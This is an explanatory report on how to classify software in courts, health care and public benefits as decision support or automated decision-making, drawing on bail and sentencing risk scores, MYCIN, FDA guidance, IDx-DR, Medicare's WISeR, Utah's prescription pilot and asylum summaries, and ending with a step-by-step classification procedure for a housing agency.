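| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Judge disagreed with the PSA | 30.1% | 24.5% |

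When given the PSA report, the judge set bail more often in cases where the PSA recommended it and less often in cases where it did not. These changes cancelled out, so the overall bail rate barely changed even though the report influenced some decisions. The report reduced disagreement between the judge and the PSA by 5.6 percentage points, but the judge still rejected almost a quarter of its recommendations.

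Whether those changes were improvements is harder to measure. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who is then arrested again, and setting bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, because the person was not released on a signature bond. Random assignment still allows a comparison, because the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released should be about the same in both groups. If the judge correctly releases more such people in one group, that group must contain fewer unnecessary bail decisions.

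In Imai and colleagues' counts, 52.4% of cases without the PSA and 53.1% of cases with it ended in release with no new arrest, so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Releases followed by a new arrest fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases. Together, these changes amount to 1.7 points fewer mistakes, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), using slightly updated data, also found no significant improvement. However, each group had fewer than 1,000 cases, so the simple comparison has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

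Estimates from the same data indicate that relying on the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary bail considerably more often than the judge's decisions did, and to more mistakes overall for non-white arrestees. The judge's decisions were clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive. The high rate of unnecessary bail under the PSA may come partly from the county's own matrix, since a more tolerant one would recommend bail less often.

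Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's factors to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions too. This is weak evidence about today's much stronger models. But any model restricted to those factors would lack some of the information the judge had, including a police account of the incident and sometimes details about the person's job and family.

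### Virginia's sentencing recommendations

Virginia built its risk score to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The state had abolished parole in 1994 and wanted to free prison beds for violent offenders. Its sentencing commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find out what predicted a new felony conviction within three years, and set a cutoff that identified the lowest-risk quarter. From July 2002, judges across the state saw a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" if an eligible defendant scored below the cutoff. They had to look further into the worksheets to find the score itself.

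Stevenson and Doleac used the cutoff as a natural experiment. Defendants one point apart on either side of it are very similar, but only the lower-scoring ones get a ticked box recommending diversion. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people who received it.

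The researchers also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. The score shifted jail and prison time from low-scoring to high-scoring defendants without changing the total for nonviolent offenders. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the score less over time.

Judges seem to have departed from the score's recommendations mainly because they had goals other than accurate prediction. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because young people seem less culpable. After Virginia adopted the score, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and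 Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

The strongest reason to regard COMPAS and the Virginia score as decision support is that they measure only the risk of another offence, while sentencing also involves punishment and deterrence. A judge who departs from a score for either of those purposes has not made a prediction error, so counting the departure as a mistake would misrepresent the decision.

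Judges' freedom to depart from a risk score can also lead to unequal treatment. Virginia's score had no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Albright (2023) found a similar problem with bail, where recommendations for leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores because some decision-makers followed the recommendations more than others. Requiring judges to follow the formula would remove these differences between people with the same score, but it would leave any bias in the criminal records used to calculate the score and would treat young defendants more harshly.

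A signature also shows little about when the score influenced the case. Around nine in ten Virginia felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and the score was available during plea negotiations. A prosecutor could offer a worse deal because of a high score, and the judge might then approve a sentence that both sides had already agreed to. The study cannot fully separate the judge's reaction to the score from the prosecutor's.

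Other evidence also suggests that risk scores have limited influence. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes judges' resistance to a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the field, finds at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far. In these courts, then, risk scores have mostly remained advice, whereas in the SCHUFA case a low credit score nearly always led to the refusal of a loan. Even so, a Virginia defendant one point above the cutoff could go to prison because of the missing tick.

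### An expert system before the adjudicator

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal in Canada, uses software earlier in the process and for a different user. It opened in 2016 for disputes in apartment buildings with shared ownership and added small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars in 2017. A person with a problem starts with the Solution Explorer, a free expert system.

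Suppose a buyer paid $1,200 for a sofa that collapsed after a month. The buyer answers questions in the Solution Explorer about what went wrong and what the seller has offered, then gets an explanation of the relevant law and a template letter asking for a refund. If the letter fails, the buyer can apply to the tribunal. The two sides may then negotiate, and a case manager can help them agree. If they cannot, a tribunal member decides, and the winner can enforce the order through the courts.

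The Solution Explorer doesn't estimate whether the buyer is honest or likely to win, and the tribunal member receives no score. The Solution Explorer may still affect the result. If a badly written question led the buyer to think, wrongly, that the time limit had passed, the buyer might give up, and no tribunal member would see the mistake. To find such errors, the tribunal would have to follow up with people who left without applying.

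### European rules for courts

The EU AI Act classifies AI used in courts as high-risk according to the task it performs. Point 8 of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI that helps a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as mediation or arbitration, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The Act's preamble excludes purely ancillary administration that does not affect justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments or handling communication between staff. It adds that AI may support judges but must not replace them in making the final decision.

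Point 8 therefore excludes a tool that blanks out witnesses' names before publication, but probably covers one that summarises their evidence for the judge, even if it recommends nothing. A score like the PSA would also be high-risk if it counts as AI, which is uncertain because its points come from a logistic regression. The exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions would not apply, because the score profiles a person. A guide like the Solution Explorer is harder to classify, but it seems to fall outside point 8 because it assists the parties and not the adjudicator.

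These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, European courts must rely mainly on data protection law, procedural law and their own rules.

### Judges and language models

Language models make the Loomis approach harder to apply because they can write a judge's reasons for a sentence. A judge who sees only a risk score must still write those reasons, and an appeal court can check whether they justify the sentence without the score.

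Colombia's Constitutional Court considered an early example in ruling T-323 of 2024. A judge in Cartagena had decided that a health insurer should cover an autistic child's treatment without charging the family fees, and had included answers from ChatGPT in the judgment. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached the decision before consulting the model. It held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning, and that judges who use it must disclose this, verify the answers and protect personal data. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which the council did in December 2024.

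The order of events mattered here in the same way as the independent reasons in Loomis, because in both cases the court could treat the software as confirming a decision the judge had reached without it. The order is just as hard to verify, since a judge who asks the model first can write a judgment that looks the same.

Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted more detailed rules in Resolution 615 of March 2025. Judges may use language models as an aid, but a model may not decide a case without the judge's guidance, checking and review, and the judge remains responsible for the result. The judge may choose whether to mention the model in the decision, although the court's internal system must record its use. That record could help an auditor find cases to examine, but a party who never learns that a model was used can't object. The resolution also bans AI that predicts crime or reoffending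 from people's traits or behaviour as a basis for judicial decisions, a use that Wisconsin permits with warnings.

### Which cases need a judge

There is a case for leaving the decision to judges even if a score predicts better. A defendant can answer a judge's concerns, and a judge can accept that a high-risk 19-year-old deserves another chance. The judge must then justify that choice publicly, and a higher court can overturn it. Leaving the decision to judges also protects their independence. If a ministry or a company can change the weights in a score that judges must follow, it can change sentences without passing a law or appearing in court. The Dane County results add some practical support, since the judge set unnecessary bail less often than the score would have.

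Little of this applies when a company claims 300 euros for an unpaid invoice and the customer does not dispute it. German courts have automated much of the work on such claims for decades. A creditor applies for a payment order, and the court's computers check the form and issue the order without examining whether the money is owed. The debtor has two weeks to object, which stops the process and can send the claim to an ordinary court. If the debtor stays silent, the creditor can obtain an enforceable order, which the debtor has another two weeks to challenge. Requiring a judge to read every such claim would delay payment and leave judges less time for disputed cases.

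The weakness of automating small claims is that people may not answer a claim they would dispute. If 800 people do not reply and 5% of them never received the letter, 40 people could face enforcement over debts they might have contested. Michigan's unemployment agency similarly counted silence against people when it found them guilty of fraud. A court that automates small claims therefore needs reliable proof of delivery, an objection form that takes a minute to complete, and an easy way to reopen a case when someone first hears of it from a bailiff.

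## Whether a clinician's power to check the advice marks the boundary in health care

In the Loomis case, neither the judge nor the defendant could see how COMPAS calculated its scores, but the court still allowed judges to consider them. American law on medical software gives more weight to whether the person receiving advice can check it. Software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice and the software meets other conditions. Researchers at Stanford University had built a program that allowed this kind of review decades before the law existed.

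### MYCIN's reasoning

MYCIN, a 1970s expert system, advised doctors on drugs for serious infections. Doctors often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work from incomplete evidence. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, translates one of its rules into English. If an organism's identity is uncertain, and it is gram-negative (a reaction to a laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

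The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (known to be true). MYCIN multiplied this factor by the certainty of the rule's least certain condition, so doubt about the facts weakened the conclusion. If the laboratory was sure of the stain but the certainty was only 0.8 for the shape and 0.6 for the aerobic growth, MYCIN multiplied 0.6 by the rule's 0.8 and gave the conclusion a certainty of 0.48.

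When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors X and Y, MYCIN combines them as

X + Y(1 − X)

With factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half of the remaining gap to certainty, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

A doctor can easily follow this arithmetic but would find it harder to judge the numbers. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a later account of the project, acknowledges that the formula approaches certainty very quickly. Ten weak rules with a factor of 0.2 each produce 0.89, even if they all reflect much the same evidence. The factors also mixed probability with danger. The team gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because it often causes fatal infections and resists common antibiotics. A doctor who read that rule could not tell how much of its weight came from the organism being likely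 and how much from the harm of missing it.

### The blinded evaluation

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. They gave the same written summaries to the program, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received was the tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer program.

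| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. The evaluators often disagreed, so MYCIN's 65% does not mean that it was wrong in 35% of cases. In one case, four evaluators would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

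The study is good evidence that MYCIN could match specialists on this task, but weak evidence that it was better, because there were only ten cases and MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings. The study also tested the program's prescriptions on their own, and nobody measured whether doctors who received MYCIN's advice treated patients better.

### Why MYCIN never prescribed

MYCIN's developers meant it to advise doctors. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, they first considered a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn about inappropriate ones. That would have required data from three separate hospital computers, so they instead built a consultant modelled on the infectious disease specialists whom other doctors call for an opinion. In their 1973 grant application, they promised "consultative advice", with explanations, to a physician who typed in the findings.

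Doctors never used MYCIN routinely, even for advice. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that a session could take 30 minutes to an hour, and that doctors would have had to retype laboratory results already stored on other computers. Most doctors were also satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics. Active work on the system stopped in late 1978, and within five years new drugs had made its knowledge base badly out of date.

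When a doctor questioned a recommendation, MYCIN could show the rules behind it, and in a later survey doctors rated explanation as the most important requirement for such a system. But a doctor who had to choose a drug for meningitis within minutes would have had little time to read those rules, however clear they were.

### The four American criteria

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The current guidance, which the FDA (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, issued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that software must meet:

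1. **Inputs.** It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. **Information.** It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendations.** It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
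4. **Independent review.** It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) set out what the agency recommends for the fourth criterion. The developer should state the software's purpose and intended users, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how it works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation. For each patient, the output should include relevant facts and show what is unknown.

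The explanation the FDA recommends is less detailed than MYCIN's, since a doctor could ask MYCIN for the individual rules behind a conclusion. A learned model could apparently meet the FDA's recommendations with a good summary of its training data and test results. A clinician could use that summary to judge how far to trust the model in general, but it may not be enough to find out why the model is wrong about one patient.

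The FDA also considers how much of the task the software automates and how urgent the decision is, because automation bias increases when clinicians have no time to look at other information. Software that raises an alarm for a possible stroke or sepsis therefore remains a device, even though a clinician decides how to respond.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation or a risk score rather than a list of options. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes how the new version relaxes this. The FDA still considers that a single specific output fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

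The guidance gives paired examples of software that now gets this lenient treatment and similar software that does not:

| Lenient treatment | Full FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
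| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |

The FDA also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, which makes sense because a short deadline mainly affects whether a clinician can check the advice. The antibiotic example is very close to MYCIN's task, but MYCIN's advice on meningitis would probably still fail the fourth criterion because treatment is so urgent.

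The agency published the first version on 6 January without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. They quote the FDA commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". A practical argument for the change is that a developer should not have to add two bad treatments to a good one just to produce a list. However, a doctor who sees a list can at least tell that there is a choice to make. When the software gives a single answer, the developer has already judged that no other option is appropriate, and that may be the judgment the doctor most needs to check.

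These criteria do not separate decision support from automated decisions. A program that marks a suspicious area on a scan for a radiologist is a device because it analyses an image, even if the radiologist can check every mark. The clinician's ability to review the advice is one of four conditions that software must meet to avoid regulation. Software that fails any of them may still do no more than advise.

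### An eye test without an eye specialist

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, is software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and makes the assessment itself. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's retinas and upload the images, which no specialist reviews before the software gives its result. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the result is either more than mild retinopathy, with a referral to an eye specialist, or negative, with advice to test again in 12 months.

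*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. The trial compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin. Of the 819 people in the analysis, 198 had the disease, and the software detected 173 of them, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*.

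Abràmoff and Lavin report that the test detected the disease in 87.2% of people who had it (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of people who did not (its specificity). Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. The margin of error for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target.

If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, these rates produce 87 correct referrals and about 84 unnecessary ones. An eye specialist will discover the unnecessary referrals. The other 13 people with the disease go home with a negative result that nobody checks until the next test a year later. Human review therefore covers only positive results, although false negatives are the more dangerous mistakes.

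Chief Healthcare Executive's *The Numbers Behind the First FDA-Approved Autonomous AI Diagnostic System* puts ophthalmologists' average sensitivity on the same standard at between 33% and 73%. This comparison is rough because the trial did not have ophthalmologists examine the same patients. The principal investigator also founded the company that makes the test. Even so, many of these patients would otherwise have had a later eye examination or none.

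The software analyses images, so it could not meet the first criterion for exempt decision support, and the company had to show that the test itself was accurate. That was a better safeguard here than asking the clinic to check each result, because a family doctor who could reliably read the photographs would have little need for the software.

Removing the specialist also raises the question of who pays when the software misses a case. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, has said that the company accepts responsibility for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association similarly said in 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses the systems cause. Neither statement binds a court. A clinic could also be at fault if it ignored a referral or tested someone outside the authorised group. The FDA's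 *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) limits the test to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

A clinician who accepts bad advice from a decision support system usually remains responsible for the treatment. This gives developers a reason to describe a product as decision support even when few of its users could realistically check its advice.

### Medicare's WISeR model

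In a programme called WISeR, a clinician who is not treating the patient makes the human decision. Under it, Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 or over, now requires approval before some treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use software to screen the requests. According to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, WISeR began on 1 January 2026 and covers services from 15 January.

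Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that CMS has said licensed clinicians will finalise any denial and that patients and providers can appeal. Each company in the pilot uses its own undisclosed algorithm. The rule requires a clinician's review where a mistake could deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrongful approval is mainly a risk to the budget.

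The companies receive a percentage of the savings from reduced spending (DLA Piper, 2026). If the share were 10%, preventing a $20,000 procedure would earn a company $2,000. CMS thinks the companies will focus on getting decisions right the first time, and it can cut their payments if it finds problems when it monitors denials. But requiring a clinician's signature does not remove the incentive to deny procedures, because the company earns the same amount whether the clinician studied the file or accepted the software's result.

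Early reports are mainly about delay. April 2026 figures from the University of Washington's medical system, published by the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, show approvals taking 15 to 20 days, up from one day for urgent requests and three days for standard ones. In a survey by the state's hospital association, approvals for procedures were taking four to eight weeks, up from about two weeks or less. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records and released about 1,000 pages. According to EFF, they show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm.

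Both organisations are critics of the programme, and hospitals have an interest in faster approvals. The figures also do not separate the effect of the software from the effect of requiring approval at all. But they show a gap in the safeguard, which requires a clinician to finalise a denial but does not stop a request from waiting three weeks without anyone deciding that it should. Such a delay may leave a patient in pain no better off than a denial would.

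These reports do not show how many denials were medically wrong, and the programme may end before anyone finds out. Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes how a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, exposed the programme to possible repeal.

### Utah's prescription renewals

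Utah is testing a system that could move from support to automation without a change to the software. In January 2026 the state allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible. The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It must pass a case to a doctor if, for example, the patient reports worrying symptoms or the drugs might interact.

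The pilot is due to run for 12 months in three phases. In the first, which covers 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, according to Healthesystems. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a doctor. Judged by who makes the final decision, the system is decision support during this phase, although Doctronic executive Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work" (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). Once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, the same software will be an automated decision system.

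In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations, so for every 100 requests, it recommended six or seven renewals that they would not have approved. Without prior review, those patients would have received their drugs unless a pharmacist intervened.

Some of those disagreements may have been matters of preference. The doctors knew what the AI had recommended, so they may also have wrongly agreed with it in some cases. They also worked for Doctronic. Utah's AI office has since begun an independent review.

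A sample of 250 patients is too small to rule out rare but serious errors. If one renewal in 500 were dangerous, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing none in 250 renewals. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 200 dangerous ones. Extending the pilot safely would require continuing to check a random sample and finding out which patients later became ill.

The state's medical licensing board asked for the programme to stop. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. This reply answers the concern about the first phase but not about what comes after it.

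Another dispute is about how much patient information the software has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and compares the information available in the pilot with what doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, because a busy doctor may also renew a drug after a glance at an incomplete file. But if a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, neither the software nor a reviewer who sees only the patient's answers would detect it.

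### When the software is more accurate than the doctor

When doctors disagree with the software about Utah's routine renewals, they can plausibly claim to know better, but that claim would be harder to make about difficult diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes a 2025 test in which Microsoft had a system called MAI-DxO work step by step through 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) gives the system's accuracy as 85.5%, against 20% for 21 experienced physicians.

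Overrides are even less likely to improve results here than in benefits cases, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis does not by itself supply the right one. In 100 such cases, the system would make about 15 mistakes. A physician might reject eight of those but find the correct diagnosis in only three, while replacing five correct diagnoses with wrong ones. About 83 of the final diagnoses would be correct, slightly fewer than with the system alone but far more than with the physician alone.

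Simulated cases leave out much of what makes medicine difficult. Carvalho and colleagues object that the physicians in Microsoft's comparison had no textbooks or colleagues to consult, and that the group was too small to support broad conclusions. The physicians were also generalists, and a hospital would normally send such hard cases to specialists, so the comparison exaggerates what patients would gain. Cases from a medical journal have a known answer and usually involve a striking illness, but many real patients have vague symptoms that go away.

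Trials in which doctors receive AI advice bear more closely on whether clinicians can check it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either a language model and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The median scores on written cases were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had the model often failed to benefit from the better answers available to them.

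Results in real clinics have been more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant across nearly 40,000 patient visits in Nairobi. Those with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study did not test the model alone, and OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the research. The assistant reviewed clinicians' decisions in the background and alerted them to possible mistakes, much like the monitoring program that MYCIN's designers had first imagined.

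Both trials used models much weaker than today's. Better software should make the advice more valuable and a doctor's disagreement less likely to be right, but it will not correct every false statement in a patient's file. The answers to questions in Microsoft's simulations were accurate, whereas in a real clinic a patient may confuse two drugs or a nurse may open the wrong record. A doctor who notices either mistake can improve the diagnosis without being a better diagnostician than the software.

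## Classifying the parts of a service when it is digitised

IDx-DR and Doctronic's renewal system each do one job. A public body that digitises a whole service will usually have several systems working on the same case, and a label that suits one may be wrong for another. Suppose the housing agency puts its allowance online using four pieces of software. A calculator applies the formula and orders the payment. A risk model scores claims for possible misreporting, and an officer decides which high scores to investigate. When a tenant asks for more money under the hardship clause, a language model summarises the file for the officer who decides. The fourth is an agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software. When records conflict, it asks the tenant for payslips and suspends the payment if none arrive within 14 days. Under the scheme's rules, the agency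 "may" suspend a payment in this situation but does not have to.

| Part | By technique | By the final human decision | By influence on the outcome | By the kind of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Written rules: expert system | Automated decision system | Automated decision system | Software may decide, because the formula gives one answer |
| Risk model | Machine learning: automated decision system | Decision support | Automated if officers nearly always follow the score | An officer must choose whom to investigate |
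| Summary | Machine learning: automated decision system | Decision support | Depends on how much of the file the officer still reads | An officer must decide the hardship claim |
| Agent | Machine learning: automated decision system | Automated decision system | Automated decision system | Software may request payslips, but an officer must decide whether to suspend |

Taken literally, Cabrera and colleagues' comparison would class the summary as an automated decision system, although the summary decides nothing. The agent falls into the same class under the first three views, but under the fourth the agency should not let it suspend payments at all. Under the influence view, the classification of the risk model and the summary can change from month to month with the officers' habits.

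### Summaries in asylum casework

The summary is the hardest part to classify because it does not recommend anything, but Canada's directive still covers such summaries. The UK Home Office has tested a similar tool on asylum claims, where an interview transcript can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. Officers who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Decisions from the two groups passed quality checks at similar rates, and no officer in follow-up interviews thought a summary had influenced a decision.

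These results show little about what happens when officers receive a faulty summary, because specialists checked every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The summaries also had no references to the transcript, so an officer who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. An MP asked how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers. The minister replied that officers must read all the evidence and that the department regularly checks the quality of decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). He did not mention anyone checking the summaries first. If officers read everything, a summary can save time only by refreshing their memory, which is how some users in the pilot described it. Someone could be refused asylum if officers start to skip parts of the transcript and the summary omits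 an important fact.

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o, released in 2024. A current model would probably leave out less, but the department would have to measure its error rate again. EIN, an immigration law information service, also reports a legal opinion that the tool may breach duties on procedural fairness, data protection and equality.

The housing agency could reduce these risks by linking each sentence of a summary to a page in the file. It could also send the summary to the tenant before the officer decides, since the tenant is the most likely to notice a missing medical letter.

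### Agents that act on a case

An agent can take several actions in a row, and the agency may want to allow only some of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and argues for controlling what an agent may do at the moment it acts, as well as which data it may read. The housing agent could detect a conflict, write to the tenant and draft a suspension, while only officers had permission to change the payment record. The agent would then be decision support for suspensions, even though it used the same model.

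Letting software take the last step may also be unlawful. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, describes how the revenue office in New South Wales automated garnishee orders, which take money for a debt directly from a person's bank account. The office issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. The state's Ombudsman reported a senior barrister's advice that the system was unlawful from early 2016 to March 2019 because "no authorised person engaged in a mental process of reasoning". The office later added a person to the process, but it was still unclear whether this made the system lawful.

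PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) reports that more than half of US federal agencies plan to pilot AI agents, but fewer than a third have an oversight framework, and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting an agent down. These figures mostly describe plans, so they do not show how often agents already affect people's benefits. The World Economic Forum (2026) advises governments to start with small pilots and "bounded autonomy", which means deciding deliberately what an agent may do.

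### A procedure for classifying each part

The agency can classify the service in seven steps, preferably before it signs a contract:

1. List every point where a tenant's position can change. For the allowance, these include the award, each monthly recalculation, selection for investigation, a request for payslips with a deadline, and suspension. The summary changes nothing by itself, so list it beside the hardship decision that it informs.
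2. Ask whether the effect follows without a person. If every officer were away for a week, the calculator would keep paying and the agent would keep suspending, but hardship claims would wait.
3. Identify the technique, including techniques inside a larger product. The agent may apply its 14-day limit as a written rule but use a language model to judge whether a blurred photograph is an acceptable payslip.
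4. Check for discretion by reading the law that governs each point, and look for judgment in the facts as well.
5. Name a reviewer wherever a person must decide, and give that officer the file, enough time and the authority to reach a different result. An officer who needs a manager's permission to restore a payment does not have that authority.
6. Measure overrides and errors separately. Nobody overrides a summary, so compare a random sample of summaries with the full files and count the omissions. For the agent, count the suspensions that officers later reverse, and contact some of the tenants who never replied.
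7. Classify the part again when its use changes. Set the triggers in advance, such as a new model, a different default setting, fewer staff or a fall in the time spent on each case.

The fourth step can be harder than it looks. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) describes an online system that registers births automatically when the parents' details match hospital records. State law prohibits obscene or offensive names, but the system let a journalist register a child as "Methamphetamine Rules". The designers had not foreseen that checking the name, unlike matching records, would require judgment.

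The seventh step matters most for software that agencies buy. Weatherall and colleagues found that agencies were considering AI features that vendors had added to products already in use. An official can turn on such a feature with one click, without the legal and technical checks that a new purchase would require.

### What follows from each classification

Legal duties differ between countries, but the following would be a reasonable minimum for the housing agency. It assumes that the agency has removed the agent's power to suspend payments.

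| | Calculator: automated, written rules | Risk model: support, learned | Summary: support, learned | Agent: automatic requests, officer suspends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | State in the award letter that software set the amount | Tell the tenant about the score when an officer makes contact | Tell the tenant and provide a copy | Say that the letter is automatic and give a telephone number |
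| Reasons | Give the rent, income and rule | Give the officer's evidence, since a score is not proof | Cite the original documents | Name the missing document and explain why suspension is justified |
| Testing | Try upheld past awards and cases around each threshold | Compare errors between groups and hide the score in a sample | Look for omissions in a sample of files | Rehearse late replies, wrong addresses and unreadable payslips |
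| Procurement | Secure the right to read and edit the rules | Secure access to the training data and notice of retraining | Require page references and notice of a new model | Require a full record of actions, limited permissions and an off switch |
| Appeal | Correct the rule and recalculate every affected award | Use a reviewer who has not seen the score | Use a reviewer who reads the file without the summary | Resume payment until someone decides the appeal |

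If the agency is concerned that telling tenants about a risk score helps people avoid detection, it can largely address this by waiting to tell them until an officer makes contact. It can also explain the kinds of data it used without publishing every weight.

On reasons for decisions, the NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) recommends telling people that an agency used automation, to what extent, and what information the system processed. It also recommends giving them the date and version of the technology and a plain explanation of how it works. The Ombudsman accepts that a prominent web page may be enough in some cases, but not always, particularly when a decision has serious effects. A tenant whose risk score changed after the system was retrained, for example, would need the version number to find out why.

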